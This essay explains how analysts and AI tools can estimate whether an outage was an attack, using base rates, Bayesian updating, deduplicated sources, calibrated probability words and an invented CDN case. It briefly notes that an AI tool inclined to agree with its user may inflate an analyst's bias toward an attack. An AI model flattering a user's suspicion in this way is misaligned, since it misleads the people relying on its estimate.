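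Well-documented cases of a chatbot wrongly asserting or denying an attack during an outage are also hard to find. Sabin's account of the false claims of November 2026 covers social media posts, not chatbots' answers. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so such errors could be common without leaving a public record.

Scoring the judgement would be difficult, partly because attacks are rare. If 8% of outages were attacks, a tool that gave every outage an 8% chance of being one would be calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074, which is better than the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench and requires no skill. A second tool might give 10 suspicious outages in every 100 a 50% chance each and the other 90 about 3% each. If five of the 10 and three of the 90 were attacks, its score would be 0.054. Both tools are calibrated, but only the second separates the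 more suspicious outages from the rest. A fair test would have to compare models' scores with the 0.074 available from the base rate alone.

A calibration test would also need many attacks. Suppose a tool gives each of 50 outages a 70% chance of being an attack. Even if the tool is perfectly calibrated, the number of attacks among them could easily be anywhere from 29 to 41. European regulators recorded only 15 malicious telecom incidents in 2024, so at that rate it would take more than two years to collect the 35 attacks expected in such a test, and longer if some did not look suspicious enough for a 70% forecast.

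Researchers can't easily add old outages to a test set, because models have been trained on reports about them. Nearly any current model can probably identify the cause of the 2023 Optus outage. Instructing a model to ignore such information doesn't work well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research from 2026 in which models told to ignore later events behaved differently from models that had never been trained on them. Researchers could instead save the public telemetry and news from the first hours of each new outage, record the models' answers at once, and wait for investigators to establish the cause. Investigators have still not done so for about 22 of the roughly 75 disruptions in Cloudflare's reviews of 2025.

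## How an AI-assisted analysis should reason and report

No published test shows how often AI tools mistake faults for attacks, so users can't rely on a track record. But they can control how a tool gathers evidence, reaches a probability and words its answer. Nobody has tested a complete procedure for this on real outages, but experimental evidence or a good argument supports each step.

### Collecting the evidence

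The analyst or her AI tool should record what each source shows, with the time and a saved copy, before interpreting any of it. AWS revised its account of the Emirati outage within four hours, so a note that cites only "AWS status page" could refer to either version.

The order in which people see evidence also matters. *Biased and Biasing* describes a forensic method called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they learn about a suspect. The FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

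Software output can also bias people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They rated a candidate as more similar if facial recognition software had supposedly given that face a high score, although the scores were random. In that task, 74% of them picked one of the three as the criminal. An analyst should therefore write down her own reading of a traffic graph before she asks an AI tool to assess it. She should also give the tool the data without naming the country she suspects.

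The next step is to trace repeated stories to their origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had near-copies at other outlets. They also showed AI models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. When they added a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but phi4 still accepted 82%.

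Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer than relying on such a note. In a test with false claims inserted into real news articles, removing copies cut the share of those claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) similarly groups records by source before the model starts writing. But software that compares wording can miss copies. Metales and colleagues' detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the stories that AI models had rewritten. The analyst or her tool therefore has to trace each story to the person, document or measurement it came from.

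Reports from one source aren't always copies of each other. Three probes in the same building, for example, share a power supply but can still fail separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a simple model to calculate how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source count as. They count as three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

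Instructing an AI tool to "count each source once" can make its estimates worse. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 followed this instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse when the reports' errors were unrelated, because they had discarded useful evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case but improved when the reports were exact copies. It is better to tell a tool to merge copies and only partly discount related measurements. Answers from several AI agents can also be related. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model, a set of documents or a tool may provide much less information than their three separate answers suggest.

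### From explanations to a probability

Before weighing the evidence, the analyst lists the possible causes: a fault at the operator, hostile action, an innocent cause shared with other organisations (such as a power failure), and something nobody has thought of yet. In some countries she should add a government shutdown. The probabilities she assigns to these causes must total 100%.

An analyst shouldn't consider the attack hypothesis alone, because people tend to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they are asked about. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram.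 The two average answers should total about 100%, but across all such pairs of questions they totalled 110%. An analyst who asks only "Was it an attack?" risks the same error, and an AI tool that tends to agree with its user may make it worse.

She then chooses a reference class and writes down its base rate, or a range if plausible classes have different rates. If she reads the clues first, she may forget this step, just as most of the British analysts who used ACH ignored the sizes of the tribes.

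By Bayes' rule, each independent clue then multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio. An AI tool can suggest the ratios and do the arithmetic, but it should show both so that readers can recalculate with different ratios. For example, the tool might multiply the odds by ten because hackers claimed responsibility, while a reader thinks the claim only doubles them.

The report should stop at the highest level of claim the evidence supports and give a separate probability for each level. In the invented bank case, the probability of a route hijack was 95%, but the probability that the neighbouring state had carried it out through a particular group was only 11%. A reader who saw only "95%" could easily mistake it for the probability that the state was responsible.

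### Revising and scoring

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), tells American intelligence analysts to name indicators that would change their judgements and to explain why any judgement changed. An analyst who has written "a login from an unknown machine would make an attack more likely" can't later count the absence of such a login as a sign of a clever attacker. Naming the missing evidence also lets the operator know which records would be worth publishing.

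Every estimate should go into a log so that someone can score it when the cause is known. This is needed because estimates can be very overconfident. In Friedman's results, when officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. These were quick survey answers, so careful analysis may do better.

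Some analysts are too cautious instead. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found systematic underconfidence. An analyst therefore can't know whether to be bolder or more cautious until she has scored her own estimates. Because attacks are rare and investigations are slow, she should also score predictions she can check sooner, such as whether the operator will blame its own software within a week.

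### Words for probabilities

The American Directive 203 and the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) both define seven ranges of probability. The directive also allows some synonyms, such as "remote" for "almost no chance".

| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
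| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales don't quite match. A 42% chance of an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The 8% base rate for European telecom incidents is "very unlikely" on the American scale and falls between two terms on the British one.

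Most readers don't know either scale. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. To test ways of reducing this confusion, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. On average, the readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% when the sentences contained only words, and by 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

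Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that the scoring penalised precision. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60% for agreement, although that range lies within the official 55–80%. With a measure that doesn't penalise precision, agreement rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for words with numbers. Adding numbers still improved agreement, so a report on an outage should print them next to the words.

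Choosing better words for probability can also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people better understood scales based on everyday use of these words than the official American and British scales of the time.

AI tools need numerical probabilities as much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn probability words into percentages. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. For example, they put "possible" at 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. If one tool reports "a possible attack" and another summarises the report, the second may treat an attack as about as likely as not.

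A confident tone does not show that a model knows the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, and many questions about a national outage meet those conditions. Users should ask for a probability and the reasons for it.

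### Confidence, and what "no evidence" means

An analysis should report how solid the basis for its probability is. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know whether an 8% estimate came from base rates alone in the first hour, and could change completely by evening, or came from a month of investigation and probably won't. The British guidance therefore asks for a separate rating of that basis, which takes into account the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

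Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence, so "moderate confidence" is of little use without an explanation. According to National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. A report should explain a confidence rating in the sentence that gives it and state the probability in a separate sentence.

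Reports should also distinguish three statements that sound alike. "Not yet examined" means that nobody has looked, so the estimate should not change. "No evidence of an attack" means that somebody looked and found nothing, which counts for little unless the search would probably have detected an attack. "Evidence of no attack" means a finding that would be hard to explain if there had been one. For example, engineers may find a bug in an authorised update and reproduce the crash on a test machine.

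It is safest to state who searched what, as in "Investigators checked a month of login records and found no intrusion." This matters especially for AI tools. A tool that has searched only the news and found no report of an attack should write that, rather than that there is no evidence of an intrusion.

### When to publish an accusation

Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *F* the cost of publishing a false one, and *S* the cost of staying silent about a true one. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *S*. Publishing is better when

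(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *S*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *S*)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as wrongly staying silent, the probability threshold for making an accusation is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If the harms are equal, it is 50%. The formula assumes that a true accusation and a justified silence do no harm. The probability must also be for the claim in the headline. A 95% chance that someone attacked a network doesn't justify naming a state that has a 40% chance of being responsible.

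A mistaken report can harm other people, and a publisher may be tempted to ignore that harm. Burlington Electric's managers, for instance, lost much of a holiday weekend because of somebody else's mistake. If the operator will publish its findings next week, staying silent now delays the news by only a week. If that delay does a tenth as much harm as permanent silence, the threshold for publishing rises from 90% to 99%.

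The rule is dangerous when the analyst is overconfident. Suppose she publishes whenever she feels 90% sure, but only 57% of those accusations are true, as with Friedman's officials. If publishing a false accusation does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, the expected harm is 0.43 × 9, or about 3.9, from publishing and 0.57 from silence. She would do nearly seven times as much harm by publishing. An analyst can also lower her threshold without noticing. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis of forensic examiners in which information irrelevant to their task lowered their thresholds, markedly raising the risk of convicting an innocent person.

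A private warning to defenders can have a much lower threshold because it needn't accuse anyone. Suppose that a needless check for an intruder does a company one unit of harm and a missed intruder does 49. A warning is then worthwhile if the probability of an intruder is above 1/50, or 2%. False warnings do more harm if companies receive so many that they stop reading them, or if one leaks, as the note about the Illinois water pump did. The sender should therefore label the warning as unconfirmed and word it so that it would do little harm if a newspaper published it.

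### Three reports on an invented outage

Websites that use Larkspur, an invented CDN in a peaceful country, start failing at 09:10 UTC. An hour later, probes in 30 countries are receiving server errors, but Larkspur's routes are still in place. A hacking group that often claims famous outages says it has flooded the network, and five news sites repeat its post. The analyst starts with a 4% chance of an attack, based on past outages at CDNs and cloud companies. She counts the group's claim once and assumes it is twice as likely after an attack as after a fault. This raises the odds from 4:96 to 8:96, a probability of about 8%. She divides the remaining 92% between a fault at Larkspur (75%), a failure at one of its suppliers (12%) and other innocent causes (5%).

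> Websites that use Larkspur have been returning server errors since 09:10 UTC. Nobody outside the company knows why. A fault in its own systems is likely (75%), and an attack is very unlikely (8%). Confidence in these estimates is low, because they rest mainly on past outages. A hacking group has claimed responsibility but offered no evidence. Signs of a traffic flood or an intrusion would make an attack more likely.

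An inflated version would be "Hackers have taken down Larkspur, several news outlets report." This counts five copies of one story as five sources and infers a culprit from the failure alone. A dismissive version would be "This is a routine technical fault, and there is no evidence of an attack." But nobody has yet examined the systems where such evidence would be.

By the next day, Larkspur has said that a configuration change crashed its software and that service returned at 12:40 when engineers reversed the change. Outside measurements agree with that time. An intruder could also have changed the configuration, so the analyst assumes that such a statement is only three times as likely after a fault as after an attack. The odds of an attack fall to 2.7:96, a probability of about 3%.

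> Larkspur says a configuration change crashed its software. Service returned when engineers reversed the change, and outside measurements match the time they gave. There is almost no chance (3%, down from 8% yesterday) that this was an attack. Confidence is moderate, because Larkspur has explained how the service failed but not who made the change. This estimate assumes that an employee made the change with permission, so evidence of an unauthorised login would overturn it.

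The sentence about permission follows the common analytical standards of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which require analysts to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. An inflated version on the second day would be "Larkspur still refuses to rule out sabotage", which treats the company's silence as evidence. A dismissive version would be "Larkspur has confirmed that there was no attack", which the company never said.

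Two weeks later, Larkspur reports in its post-mortem that someone used an engineer's stolen password to make the change. An independent security company has examined the login records and agrees. If such findings are 1,000 times as likely after an attack as after a fault, the probability of an attack rises to about 97%.

> Correction: the Larkspur outage was almost certainly (97%) an attack. An intruder used a stolen password to make the change that crashed the software. Confidence is high because an independent company has checked the login records. The report published the day after the outage put the chance of an attack at 3% because it wrongly assumed that an employee had made the change with permission. The evidence doesn't identify the intruder, and it contradicts the hacking group's story that it flooded the network.

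An inflated version would now read, "A hostile state brought down Larkspur, as we first reported within the hour." Nothing in the evidence points to a state, and the original story was wrong about the method and probably about the people. A dismissive version would read, "A configuration change caused the outage, as Larkspur said at the time." This is accurate but leaves out the intruder.

On this one outage, which was an attack, the writer who inflated the story would outscore the careful analyst. If "hackers have taken down Larkspur" amounts to a 95% probability, the writer's Brier score is 0.0025 and the analyst's, for an estimate of 8%, is 0.85 (lower is better). But if each repeated that estimate for 100 outages, eight of them attacks, the analyst would average 0.07 and the writer 0.83. The log has to cover every estimate, because readers who remember only the famous case would trust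 the wrong person.

### Three objections

A report can be careful and still short, which partly answers the objection that nobody will read it. Directive 203 calls for the main message first, and each of the Larkspur reports takes under a minute to read. An inflated headline will probably still reach more people than "nobody outside the company knows why", and no procedure can prevent that. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that numbers were more likely than words to convey uncertainty accurately as people retold a message, which matters when most readers see only a summary.

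Evidence is mixed on whether forecasters are more credible when they state probabilities in numbers rather than words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers made forecasters more credible if they had given a low probability to an event that then happened, as in the Larkspur case. Numbers made them less credible if the event didn't happen, and made no difference when the forecast probability was high. In the same experiments, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, so an analyst who uses numbers should state any recommendation separately, such as "customers should change their passwords".

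The second objection is that numbers make an estimate look more precise than it is. The British government says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. The 8% for Larkspur is indeed rough, because it depends on an assumed base rate and an assumed ratio. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals became more overconfident when they had to give numbers, especially those who were already poor at estimating. However, professionals who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information.

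Vague words don't remove the error, though. Statements that Friedman's officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. People can also use vague words to mislead. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* that people chose between words and numbers strategically when they wanted to persuade. A reasonable compromise is to give a range with the assumptions behind it, such as "5–20%, mainly because few past CDN outages were attacks".

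The third objection is that caution favours attackers, who gain time while analysts wait for a 90% probability. It has some force against a rule that ignores the harm silence can do. Directive 203 says that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The threshold formula includes the harm of silence, so the threshold falls when the public needs to act. If an intruder is still inside a hospital's network, staying silent about a real attack may do as much harm as a false alarm, in which case a 50% probability would be enough to announce a suspected attack. Analysts can warn defenders privately at a much lower probability.

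The rule does protect attackers who work through intermediaries, because the probability that a particular state is responsible may never reach 90%. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of them, but it would also reward anyone who plants a false flag.
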